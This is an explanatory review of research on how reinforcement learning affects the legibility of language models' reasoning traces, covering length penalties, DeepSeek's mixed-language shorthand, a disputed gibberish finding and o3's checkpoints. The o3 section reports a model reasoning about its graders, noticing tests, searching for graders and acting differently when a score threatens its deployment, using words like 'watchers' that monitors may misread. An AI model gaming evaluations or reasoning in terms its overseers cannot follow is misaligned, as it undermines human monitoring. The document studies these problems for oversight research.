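Qwen's result is the experiment's best evidence for the novelty hypothesis. Qwen went through the same reward training as the other models, and the same readers were given its traces, yet these were about as legible after reward as after imitation. If a lack of example solutions were enough to make a model's traces less legible, Qwen's should have become less legible too. Qwen also had far more correct outputs to learn from, so a weak training effect alone does not explain why its traces stayed legible.

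But the comparison covers only three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in size and accuracy as well as in how new the task was. It is 50% larger, and after reward training it got 79% of the problems right, while Llama got 23% and Gemma 12%. Traces that lead to wrong answers may be harder to predict because the reasoning in them is confused. Matching accuracy within each model doesn't remove this difference between models. It would be more convincing to train Qwen on problems it can't yet solve and see whether its traces also become harder to follow.

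Gemma drifted less than Llama, although the task was newer to Gemma, judging by the accuracy figures, and so might have caused more drift. Sullivan and Koller suggest that a model that rarely succeeds gets too few rewards to move far from where it began. That is reasonable, but if more novelty can mean either more drift or less, anyone testing the hypothesis needs to specify in advance how hard a task must be for drift to peak.

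### Whether separate runs can read each other

Sullivan and Koller then replaced the outside readers with the other runs of the same model trained by the same method. For example, the five Gemma runs trained by reward read one another, and so did the five trained by imitation. If reward training pushed every run towards the same new dialect, the reward-trained runs should read one another well even when outside readers did poorly.

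For Llama and Gemma, reward-trained runs read each other's traces less well than imitation-trained runs did. The researchers conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, as the convention account predicts.

However, all five imitation runs copied the same human solutions, and that shared style alone could make them good at predicting one another's traces. The reward runs had no such examples, so they could score worse even if none had developed a consistent style of its own. The test shows that their traces were less mutually predictable than those of models trained on the same text, but not that the runs developed five separate idiolects.

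A better comparison would include the run that wrote the trace. If a run has an idiolect, it should predict the endings of its own traces better than its sibling runs can. If it does no better, the traces are hard for every run to predict, not private to the one that wrote them. Sullivan and Koller don't report how well runs predict their own traces. It would also be useful to train each imitation run on a different set of human solutions, so that the runs share no examples.

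Qwen's runs showed the opposite pattern. Those trained by reward read each other much better than those trained by imitation did, a difference of 0.56. Part of this difference must reflect the readers' skill, because it fell to 0.39 when the researchers matched the checkpoints for accuracy. The rest may have come from narrowing. If all five runs sharpened the same existing solutions, each would predict the others easily. Zhou and Li saw strong narrowing in a larger model from the same Qwen family. If narrowing also occurred here, Qwen's reward runs would have become easier for each other to read while moving further from human language as Sullivan and Koller define it, and the reading test would be a poor substitute for the quantity in their theorems.

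Some drift also follows the same pattern across runs. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that when models were trained with GRPO on GSM8K problems translated into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian, their traces moved back towards the language that dominated their original training, whatever language the question was in. An investigator could predict this shift without knowing anything about the run.

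The self-reading test is therefore consistent with each run developing its own idiolect, but it is only weak evidence for this, because random drift would also make runs diverge.

### Small models and familiar problems

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models are small, that they used only one set of problems, and that the drift they saw is far milder than the illegible passages in some frontier models' traces. The reader models were about the same size or smaller, at 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. A company would probably use a much stronger monitor, which might follow these traces without difficulty. Kirchner and colleagues used much larger models and had people do the checking, so their result makes it less likely that legibility loss occurs only in tiny models.

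It is harder to know whether school arithmetic is a good stand-in for a frontier task. The problems were new to Llama and Gemma, but everything in them already had an ordinary name. A model working on an unsolved problem may need to refer to things that have no established name, which would give it more reason to invent labels. It would also start with a much better command of English than a 1-billion-parameter model, which would help it explain those labels.

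The experiment also lacked the main pressure that shortens human references, because a long correct answer earned as much reward as a short one, provided it stayed below the 256-token cap. Llama's reward-trained traces often restated the question and repeated stock phrases such as "the total number of". They were harder to follow for some reason other than the shortening seen in the picture-matching game, where partners trimmed descriptions they had already agreed on.

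## A length penalty that changes grammar

Sullivan and Koller's arithmetic experiment gave no extra reward for brevity. In October 2026, Clark and colleagues reported one that did. They gave a small language model a task in which most sentences had a longer and a shorter correct wording, and deducted a little reward for each token. The model came to use the shorter wording almost every time. In a separate study of nine leading or near-leading models, the researchers counted features that tend to slow readers down and found that most were more common in the models' replies than in paraphrases of those replies.

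### One event, two sentences

The model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received a structured record of an event and had to write one past-tense sentence that contained every phrase exactly as given. One record gave the event as "mail", with "he" as the agent, "the kids" as the recipient and "a book" as the thing mailed. Both "He mailed a book to the kids" and "He mailed the kids a book" were correct, but the second is one token shorter.

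Training used four such choices. One was the "mailed" pair, and two involved an optional "that", as in "the book (that) the professor wrote" and "knew (that) the answer was wrong". The fourth, between "picked up the book" and "picked the book up", was a control because both versions are equally long.

A correct, properly formatted sentence received a reward of 1, minus λ for each token. The researchers trained the model for 500 steps with GRPO, which favours the higher-scoring outputs in each group, and sampled 16 sentences per record. They ran each combination of λ (0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1) and KL penalty weight β (0 or 0.04) three times.

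At the lowest penalty, the incentive to use shorter wording was tiny. If all 16 sentences are correct and half use the shorter wording, the short ones score 0.005 above the group's average and the long ones 0.005 below it. A single wrong sentence among 15 correct ones would score about 0.94 below the average. But the model had to include every phrase, which left few other ways to save tokens, so the small incentive consistently favored the shorter wording.

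Clark and colleagues left out DeepSeek's division by the spread of scores. With that division, the same 16 sentences would get about +1 or −1 whether λ was 0.01 or 0.1. If a developer keeps it, a penalty that looks negligible can therefore put strong pressure on wording, at least on questions the model always gets right.

### Dropping "that" almost every time

Without a KL penalty, every λ above zero had nearly the same effect. On new sentences, the model used the shorter wording in over 98% of its correct outputs for both trained "that" constructions.

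Runs with neither penalty ended anywhere from 0% to 100% short, depending on the random seed. Wording drifted in these runs too, but in no consistent direction. This fits the prediction that, without a length penalty, wording may drift but need not get shorter. There were only three runs per setting, though the contrast is large.

The length penalty also made the runs more alike. They all settled on the same short forms, so a monitor that could read one run could read the others. This probably happened because English already had one obvious way to save the token. Everything in the task already had a short form, so the task could not test whether runs would invent different ones.

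With the KL penalty, the preference for short forms rose more gradually as λ increased. By the researchers' formula, a model that starts out using a short form half the time would use it 56% of the time at a λ of 0.01, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1.

People vary their use of "that" with the context. *Form and function*, a paper on how readers interpret the optional word, describes a corpus analysis in which "that" was most likely to appear after "worry" and least likely after "guess". Listeners expect a clause after "guess" because one nearly always follows. A clause rarely follows "worry", so "that" helps by signalling that one is coming. A model that drops the word everywhere also drops it where it helps most. The harm in any one sentence is small, because a reader who briefly takes "knew the answer" to be the whole thought will recover at the next word.

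### How far the habit spread

The researchers then tested six choices that were not part of the training, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two wordings.

| Longer wording | Shorter wording | Tokens saved | Shift towards the shorter wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure that the door was locked | sure the door was locked | 1 | Yes |
| slowly so that we could follow | slowly so we could follow | 1 | Yes |
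| the roof of the old house | the old house's roof | 1 | Only without a KL penalty |
| all of the cookies | all the cookies | 1 | Little room, as the starting model already preferred it |
| in order to catch the train | to catch the train | 2 | No |
| it was hit by a branch | a branch hit it | Usually 2 | No |

The first two closely resemble the trained constructions. Of the four more distant ones, only the possessive shifted. The model had learned to drop "that", and perhaps to reorder nouns to avoid a preposition, as in both "mailed the kids a book" and "the old house's roof". It had not learned to save tokens wherever possible, because the last two constructions would have saved the most and did not shift. A length penalty on one kind of problem will therefore probably affect similar phrasing elsewhere without compressing everything a model writes. However, commercial training covers far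 more kinds of text, so a penalty there has many more constructions to act on.

Directors in the tangram game also dropped most of their conjunctions, a class that includes "that", but mostly by cutting whole phrases that their partners no longer needed. In the transcripts from Hawkins and colleagues, the three-word sequences that declined most included "look like a" and "to the right". Qwen cut a word but had to keep all the information, because a sentence with a missing phrase counted as wrong. The Qwen experiment is good evidence that pressure on length is enough to compress syntax, but it could not test whether a model would also cut explanations that an outsider needs.

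### Features that slow readers down

To see whether widely used models write in a compressed way, Clark and colleagues collected text from four Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. They added five smaller ones from Meta's Llama and Ai2's Olmo families. The models chatted with a simulated user, fixed bugs in real software projects and wrote school essays, although the smaller ones did not do the coding and two of them wrote only essays. The researchers measured these features:

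| Feature | Example from a model | Likely difficulty for a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" or "which" | "the job you hate" | Nothing marks where the clause starts |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "class-time shutdown requirement" | It may be unclear which noun modifies which |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The word has to be reclassified |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that usually needs a living one | "the time objection misunderstands" | The literal meaning does not fit |
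| Long distance between related words | "had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims" | "Had" has to stay in memory until "claims" |
| Rare word sequences, including pairs absent from a reference collection | "verified red" | The next word is hard to predict |

Claude Opus 5 used "verified red" four times in one coding conversation, apparently to mean that a test had failed on the original code. Programmers already call a failing test red, so the phrase looks more like shortened human jargon than an invented label.

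All nine of the larger models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate grammatical subjects than the human writers did. But for these two features, the researchers had no human figures from chat or coding, so they used essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The essays had earned high marks, but some of the gap may exist only because leading models have a wider vocabulary than teenagers. Where the researchers did have a human baseline for chat, it came from film and television subtitles, which are closer to speech than a chatbot's replies.

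The researchers also made a comparison that does not depend on human writers, using software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If a feature became rarer after translation, the model had probably chosen it over a plainer way of saying the same thing. Rare word sequences became less common for nearly all the larger models in all three settings. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that" mostly became less common too. Clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that the models had been leaving out an optional word.

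Translation software tends to produce common phrasing, so it would remove some unusual wording from any text. The Llama models' text changed little, which suggests that this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect, but plain writing also has less unusual wording to remove.

The changes were smaller for essays than for chat and coding. Clark and colleagues speculate that long exchanges encourage compression, much as people use shorter phrases for things they refer to repeatedly. Essays also differ from chats in style, so a better test would compare early and late replies in the same conversation.

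### From base model to reasoning model

Ai2 releases Olmo models from several stages of training, so we can see how the features change as training proceeds. The round trip had larger effects on the instruction-following model than on the base model, and larger effects still on the reasoning model, Olmo Think, which resembled the leading models.

Clark and colleagues suspect that training on automatically checked answers causes the compression. They note that training on human feedback is a less likely cause because it tends to reward longer outputs. The Olmo results fit this explanation but can't isolate the cause, since the training stages differ in more than the reward. Olmo Think also ran under a different system prompt from the other models in chat and essays. Pressure for brevity may have made its replies denser, but its reasoning was still so long that seven of its ten chats hit a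 20,000-token limit early.

### A newer model that is easier to read

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, goes against the trend. It scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight the margins of error did not overlap. Oberoi (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*, reports Anthropic's claim that the new model improves on Opus 5's communication, which had been a concern for users.

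Two other measurements are consistent with this. The marketing agency Graphite scored how far models' word choice in articles differed from people's, and the score fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5 (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*). *AI 写作特征减少* (杨, 2026) reports figures from Arena, a service that compares chatbots, in which the average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.0 while the average reply grew from 453 words to 481.

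The new model was also cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports a 40% saving on typical work. In Clark and colleagues' five coding sessions, Opus 5.5 cost $12.35 and Opus 5 cost $53.53. The price per token was only 20% lower, so most of the saving must have come from processing fewer tokens, input and output combined. A model can evidently use fewer tokens overall without making its replies denser.

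Clark and colleagues point out that developers can reward models for communicating well. But users complain about the replies they see, and a company could make those clearer without changing the hidden reasoning.

### From replies to reasoning traces

The study of existing models covered only replies addressed to a user, not hidden reasoning or even what the models wrote between steps of a coding task. Reasoning traces might be more compressed, since they don't have to satisfy a user, and those of DeepSeek V3.2 do contain a lot of shorthand.

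The researchers also didn't test whether anyone misunderstood the text. They counted features that earlier studies had linked to slower or harder reading, and some of these occur in ordinary English phrases that nobody misreads, such as "the job you hate". A model acting as a monitor may have even less trouble, because it can look back at any earlier word, while a person has to remember it.

The closest evidence on traces comes from *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a LessWrong post about work by Luc Feron and a colleague. They trained Qwen3-4B and another small model on mathematics, with a length penalty that applied only to correct solutions. At the extreme, Qwen's outputs shrank to about 15% of their original length. The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, models trained with a stronger penalty were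 more likely to cite it as a reason in their traces. Shorter traces were more faithful on this test, though the researchers could not explain why.

The researchers did not measure grammar, but they found that the models saved tokens in other ways. The models wrote "wait", a common sign of rechecking, less often per token. When asked to count the spelling errors in a text, Qwen sometimes checked whole paragraphs instead of single words, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. A trace contains many steps a model can skip, so a length penalty may remove checks before it changes the wording much. When asked to return a complete revised program, Qwen often left out code it only had to copy. A second model that read the traces could not detect this, because Qwen had not written down its decision to omit the code.

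## DeepSeek's open models: mixed languages, shorthand and a disputed measurement

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its large reasoning models, so anyone can run them and read their full traces. Its reports also describe how it trained the models in more detail than most companies give. DeepSeek found that the traces mixed English and Chinese, and outside readers found that they drifted into a clipped shorthand. Much of the evidence for a third claim, that DeepSeek-R1 often lapsed into gibberish, came from a badly configured server.

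### Two languages in one trace

DeepSeek deliberately placed no constraints on how R1-Zero reasoned because it thought human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the resulting traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The paper attributes the mixing to the starting model, which had learned mainly from text in those two languages. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, so switching languages partway through did not lower it.

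The number of words such as "wait", "however" and "verify" in R1-Zero's traces also rose five- to sevenfold, partly because the traces grew longer. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek doubled the cap on output length. These words kept their usual meanings, so they lengthened the traces without making them more private.

For the released R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

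language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

An English trace of 400 words, 20 of them Chinese, scores 0.95. Replacing those 20 words with English would raise the score by 0.05, which is small if a right answer earns 1. But R1's training also divided score differences by the spread of scores within each group of outputs. When every output in a group was right, a difference of a few hundredths could therefore put strong pressure on the model, as a small length penalty can.

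The language reward depends only on which language each word belongs to, so it discourages mixing languages. It doesn't discourage clipped English or English words with new meanings, the two kinds of drift that resemble human conventions, because a trace written in either way would still earn the full language reward.

DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that had started from the same kind of readable example traces as R1. Despite that start, the model's language became less consistent as training continued without the reward. With the reward, consistency held steady, performance in mathematics stayed about the same, and performance in coding fell slightly. DeepSeek reports this comparison only for the smaller model, so the effect on R1's performance could be different.

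The loss in coding might suggest that mixing languages helps a model think, but it doesn't show that the model invented anything, as a participant in an online discussion of DeepSeek's traces pointed out. If the model were copying a person's rough notes word for word, a rule against the notes' style could hurt performance just as much.

DeepSeek then used the partly trained R1 to produce new examples for supervised fine-tuning. It kept only traces that led to correct answers, and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek trained the base model on these and about 200,000 others, then ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning with the language reward still in place. R1's readability therefore comes from outcome-based training combined with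 repeated efforts to keep the traces clean.

### What later reports changed

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a reward for reasoning tasks that combines a correct result, a length penalty and language consistency. The length penalty matters most here because R1's published reward did not include one. The report also says that a weak KL penalty, or none at all, can improve results in fields such as mathematics. Under Clark and colleagues' formula, combining a length penalty with little or no KL penalty most favours shorter wording. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much computing for this later training as for the model's original training, which left ample training for such an effect to develop.

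Two other changes probably reduced drift. DeepSeek stopped dividing by the spread of scores, so a small penalty on length stayed small. It also limited which words the model could try during training by using top-p sampling, which draws the next token only from the most probable candidates, enough to cover a set share of the total probability. If that share is 95% and the word "so" has a 97% chance of coming next, a Chinese word with a 1% chance can't appear. DeepSeek applied the same cut-off when it updated the model, and found that combining this with top-p sampling preserved language consistency.

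This method may also make new labels less likely to emerge. Outcome-based training can only reinforce wording the model has produced, and a label nobody has used before usually starts out very improbable. The report covers only language mixing, so this wider effect is a guess.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with a different length penalty for each level. At the highest level, the model also receives an instruction to "explicitly write out your entire deliberation process". Such an instruction encourages the long reasoning that length penalties discourage, and a user can change the balance by choosing a level.

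In the final stage of V4's training, DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation, rather than rewarding answers. The new model wrote its own outputs, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This method passes on a specialist's wording along with its skill. If the mathematics and coding specialists had developed different labels, the merged model could inherit both sets and use each in its own field.

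During tasks that involve tools, V4 also keeps its reasoning traces for the whole conversation, which can run to a million tokens, whereas V3.2 discarded them whenever the user sent a new message. V4 can therefore define a label once and still use it many messages later. A monitor that reads only the latest message would miss the definition, like the overhearers who joined the picture-matching game at the third round.

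### Abbreviations that save no tokens

In 2026, 1a3orn examined DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning traces for signs of a new language. The test questions were puzzles about the order of several events, each named after an animal. Anyone can generate unlimited puzzles of this kind, so the model had almost certainly not seen these before. But they require only a narrow range of reasoning, and traces on other subjects may look different.

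The traces became terser as they went on. Early passages mostly had complete sentences, while later ones dropped verbs and even the spaces after commas. Forms of "to be", such as "is" and "are", became less common, and this happened at different randomness settings. A few Chinese words also appeared despite the language-consistency reward, including 至少 ("at least"), which made sense in context.

At first sight, this is what the convention account predicts. The model refers to the same few animals again and again, it has learned under a length penalty, and its wording shrinks. But if the penalty had shaped the abbreviations, they should take fewer tokens than the words they replace. Many do not:

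| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

None of these four abbreviations saves a token, and two use one more than the full word. The model also used tokens to write out the list matching each animal to its abbreviation. To check whether the abbreviations saved tokens later, 1a3orn took a 92-token passage that used them and restored the full words, which shortened it to 89 tokens.

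A person writing by hand would save effort with "Dg" because it has fewer letters. 1a3orn infers that V3.2 is imitating people's rough notes from its original training data rather than inventing its own code. The inference is strong for the abbreviations.

The argument is weaker for the missing verbs, because leaving out "is" does save a token, so the length penalty may well have encouraged it. The penalty could also have made rough notes, a style people already used, more common because they are shorter overall. The model would then have picked up the wasteful abbreviations along with the useful omissions, like the lucky red socks in 1a3orn's comparison.

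Another difference from the picture-matching game is that V3.2 removes small words from inside its sentences, as people do in notes and telegrams, while the game's directors mostly dropped whole phrases. V3.2 also writes out its list of abbreviations, so a monitor that reads from the beginning can look them up.

DeepSeek's experimental model V3.2-Speciale, trained with a reduced length penalty, could help separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of imitation. If Speciale's traces on the same puzzles were just as terse, the penalty would probably not be the cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and added new material on mathematical proofs.

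### A typing mistake by a model that doesn't type

Most of the Chinese words fit their context, but 1a3orn occasionally found characters that made no sense in place of ones that sound the same and would have fit. In one trace, which another forum user had spotted, the model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". Both phrases end in a character pronounced dào.

People who write Chinese on a computer often type the sound of a word in Latin letters and then pick the character from a list, so it is easy to pick the wrong one. A language model doesn't use a keyboard, and the wrong character is no shorter than the right one, so the model most likely learned the mistake from people who were typing quickly. Such errors were rare, so they are better evidence about where the Chinese phrases came from than about the traces as a whole.

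1a3orn read hundreds of traces from several companies' open models and concluded that the odd passages in them nearly always imitate human shorthand. The main exception was OpenAI's o3, whose strange vocabulary does not resemble human notes.

### Human shorthand can still be hard to read

Participants in the discussion of this analysis replied that shorthand can be hard to understand even when it comes from humans, because someone can write dense notes in recognisable English that nobody else can follow. One participant thought this was the most likely way for traces to stop providing readable evidence of misbehaviour, without the model trying to hide anything.

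The 1968 study of colour names supports the reply, because people struggled most with names that strangers had written for themselves. A model that imitates people's private notes is likewise imitating text that was never meant for an outside reader.

1a3orn expects traces to become denser as models improve, but argues that English can get denser and stay readable. Good essayists pack far more into a sentence than today's models do, and people can still follow them. That is true, but essayists choose their words so that strangers can understand them, and outcome-based training gives a model no reason to do the same.

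The origin of the shorthand still matters for monitoring. A monitor model should be able to read shorthand that comes from human notes, because it has learned from much the same notes. It would not have that advantage with labels that acquired their meanings during another model's training. V3.2's puzzle traces contain good evidence of shorthand borrowed from human notes and no evidence of invented labels, though counts of verbs and tokens could not reveal a familiar word used with a new meaning.

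### Gibberish from a misconfigured server

A 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, seemed to show a much more serious problem. Its author, who writes online as Jozdien, asked R1 each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times, removing the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. GPT-4o then scored each trace, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. R1's traces averaged 4.30, and the paper reported that 29.4% scored above 7.

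This surprised nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous researcher, who had used R1 extensively and usually found its traces fluent. The bad examples in the paper looked like words drawn almost at random, such as one that began "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts". nostalgebraist had seen badly configured servers produce similar text, in R1's answers as well as its traces, and suspected that the company hosting the model for Jozdien had caused the problem.

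For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran Jozdien's code again and changed only the hosting company, from Targon to Novita. The results were very different:

| | Targon (original run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the re-run scored above 5, and only three scored 5. Jozdien had recalled that the legible traces came from companies that ran R1 in a compressed form, with its weights stored at lower precision, which would have made the gibberish the more authentic output. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies had used the same kind of compression. The accuracy figures help to show which server was at fault, because the copy that wrote gibberish did worse on hard questions, as one would expect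 of a damaged copy.

The difference was largest on questions where the original traces were hardest to read. When a question's three original traces had an average illegibility score of 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the re-run. These questions were clearly harder than most, since R1 still got nearly half of them wrong in the re-run, but it could attempt them in readable English and was more accurate when it did.

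The best check would be to run R1 on DeepSeek's own servers, but the company no longer offers it there. Still, 1a3orn and another forum user, lbernick, also failed to reproduce the unintelligible traces. There is strong evidence that faulty hosting produced most of R1's gibberish.

### What the original author still defends

Jozdien found the re-run convincing and accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results, so the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jozdien also said the right precaution would have been to test each hosting company's copy of the model for accuracy before using it. The same precaution applies to anyone who studies open models through rented servers, because a hosting fault can look like an effect of training.

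But Jozdien still thought the paper's results on whether models get any use out of illegible reasoning were interesting. In one test, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, more legible traces were not noticeably more accurate overall, although they were more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others. Jozdien also thought the findings on Alibaba's Qwen models might depend less on the hosting company, but was not confident of this.

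Jozdien also questioned one of nostalgebraist's inferences. R1 did better with readable traces, but Jozdien argued that the unreadable ones might still have been better than no reasoning at all, and that a model's ability to use text a monitor can't follow is worrying even when plain English would have worked better. nostalgebraist agreed with the distinction. The re-run had compared unreadable reasoning with readable reasoning, and had not tested what would happen if R1 stopped when its trace became unreadable.

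The distinction is fair, but it matters less for R1 than for a model whose own training produced the odd text. If a faulty server inserted the gibberish, any success R1 had afterwards shows that it can recover from noise, not that it had learned to store meaning in strange words.

The correction also leaves a gap in the evidence on R1-Zero, DeepSeek's purest case of outcome-based training. The paper had scored it at 4.59, only slightly worse than R1. If accurate, the two scores would mean that DeepSeek's efforts to clean up R1's traces had achieved little, but if hosting faults inflated either score, the comparison is unreliable. DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero as hard to read still stands, but *DeepSeek-R1* does not measure how often R1-Zero's traces were unreadable for reasons other than mixed languages.

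This gap adds to a wider disagreement about whether outcome-based training makes reasoning unreadable. Those who think it does argue that R1 is readable only because DeepSeek intervened, so it isn't evidence that such training leaves language intact. nostalgebraist objects that their theory becomes impossible to refute if they count every unreadable model in its favour and attribute every readable one to hidden countermeasures. The first argument holds for R1, since DeepSeek published its countermeasures, but the objection has more force for companies that publish nothing about how they treat reasoning traces.

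### Judges that disagree

The dispute also raised doubts about using a language model to score legibility. Jozdien said that GPT-4o had given inflated illegibility scores to some traces that were readable but hard to follow. The three worst traces in the re-run illustrate the problem. GPT-4o's explanation for one of them mentioned "complex chemical notation that may confuse readers", which comes from the subject rather than from R1's language.

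*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, by lbernick, describes the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using models as judges. Different judges scored illegibility inconsistently, and lbernick suspected that they were penalising Chinese words even when these made sense in context. If so, a readable DeepSeek trace that used 至少 ("at least") correctly would look like evidence of drift. The scale from Emmons and colleagues penalises a change of language by design.

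A judge that marks down coherent Chinese can still miss semantic drift, so its average score can overstate or understate how much a monitor would misunderstand. lbernick considered such scores useful for choosing traces to examine, but perhaps too imprecise to show whether illegible text helps a model reason.

Illegibility scores can mislead when trace length is ignored, as an experiment with QwQ, one of Alibaba's reasoning models, shows. lbernick gave QwQ complete traces, had it answer several times from each one, and compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on the same question. Traces that GPT-4o had scored as more illegible led to more correct answers, so the strange text seemed to help, but the effect disappeared when lbernick controlled for trace length.

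## OpenAI's o3: ordinary words that changed meaning during training

The best evidence of familiar words taking on new meanings comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compared checkpoints from o3's training. It found that as training went on, o3 wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to whatever might be grading or monitoring it.

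Bronson Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. Their jobs gave them access to checkpoints the public has never seen.

### Four words at successive checkpoints

The checkpoints come from reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. They are more useful here than the released model because later training could have changed its wording. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't describe the reward in detail or say whether it included a length penalty.

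Their main subject was metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Suppose a test has a model keep the logs at a treatment plant. Reasoning about which keywords the test's scoring software checks for would be metagaming, but reasoning about whether the plant's inspector will notice a false entry would not, because the inspector is part of the story.

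The researchers followed the vocabulary through five test scenarios: a log-keeping task like this one, an impossible coding task, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a survey about seeking power, and a quiz on which a high score had bad consequences for the model. For each checkpoint, they sorted the uses of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" by whether the word referred to something inside or outside the scenario. In the prisoner's dilemma, "scoreboard" could mean the players' points or the record of how the model was doing on the test. Early checkpoints rarely used these words. Later ones used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to something outside the scenario.

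### A new meaning or a new topic?

That share could rise without any word changing its meaning, because o3 was also writing more about oversight in general. On alignment tests, for example, the proportion of traces in which o3 wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Suppose an early checkpoint writes "scoreboard" ten times, eight times for points in a game and twice for the outside grader. If a later checkpoint discusses the grader six times as much but names everything as before, it will write "scoreboard" eight times for the points and 12 times for the grader. The share of uses that refer to the grader will have risen from 20% to 60%.

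To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to find o3's mentions of the grader and count the names it uses. If o3 called the grader a "scoreboard" in 1% of mentions early in training and 15% later, its naming habits would have changed, regardless of how much it wrote about grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya instead started with the words and counted what they referred to. Their result is strong evidence that o3 used these words for its overseers, but weaker evidence that training changed what the words meant.

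o3's use of "watchers" is close to the word's ordinary meaning. 1a3orn, who traced DeepSeek's shorthand to human notes, sees uses like this as ordinary jargon, well short of a new language. Schoen never claimed that o3 had a new language, but thinks the changes in meaning go further than jargon. "Aggregator" is better evidence for Schoen's view, because few readers would guess that it refers to part of a grading system. A monitor that interpreted it as a news site or data software would miss that the model was reasoning about oversight.

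### "Redwood" as a name for any safety test

METR noticed while evaluating GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, that it sometimes realised it was being tested but named the wrong tester, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI", and in one it appeared about once every 3,000 tokens. It also appeared alongside names such as "PharmaQualityBot" when the model recalled similar tasks, which it may have made up.

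Similarly, people broaden a brand name when they call any vacuum cleaner a Hoover. Labels in the communication games usually narrowed in meaning instead, as when two trained agents used "Mike has a hat" for something more specific than its literal meaning. A monitor that takes "Redwood" literally will interpret it as suspicion of one particular organisation, when the word may only mean that the task looks like a safety test. But a monitor that has information about this usage can easily allow for it.

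### Words that a frequency count would miss

Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to identify the new uses. They could find stranger words automatically, using a method from an earlier paper that compares a word's frequency in the traces with its frequency in general web text. In traces from graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in web text.

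"Watchers" doesn't stand out in the same way, and sentences containing it usually make sense with its normal meaning. A search for unusually frequent words will therefore find the ones that already look wrong, but may miss the ones most likely to mislead a monitor.

Manual review also limits how far the result generalises, because the reviewers picked these words after noticing something odd about them and may have overlooked others that changed. Tracking a random sample of ordinary nouns would show whether much of o3's vocabulary changed meaning or only a few words.

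### More about oversight, in traces of the same length

In the log-keeping scenario, the share of traces with metagaming rose steadily during training, while the number of tokens per trace stayed roughly constant. The model therefore wasn't mentioning oversight more just because it was writing more, and pressure to save words is a poor explanation for the change.

Individual references could have become shorter even though the total stayed constant, and the researchers did not count tokens per mention. But the new words don't seem meant to save space. "Aggregator" is longer than "grader", and "scoreboard" is longer than "score", at least in letters.

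Other results suggest that o3's reasoning about oversight was more than filler. The quiz had two versions, one in which a high score would block the model's deployment and one in which a low score would. During training, reasoning about being in a test increased in the first version but not in the second. Later checkpoints also searched their working environment more often for a grader they assumed was there. The model was evidently responding to incentives, though these results don't show that any particular word affected what it did. Replacing "watchers" with "graders" in a trace would test that more directly.

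Even after reading the complete traces, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell why the model misbehaved when it did. The late checkpoint wrote "Myself" where a person would write "I", and produced sentences such as "They can inspect vantage of conversation". In an online discussion, Schoen added that the traces wander so much, and depend so heavily on the model's own vocabulary, that they fit many incompatible explanations for its behavior. A glossary of the model's vocabulary would therefore solve only part of the problem of monitoring it.

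### Loops of "disclaim" and "illusions"

The released o3 is better known for passages such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Such degenerate repetition is much easier to notice than a new use of "watchers".

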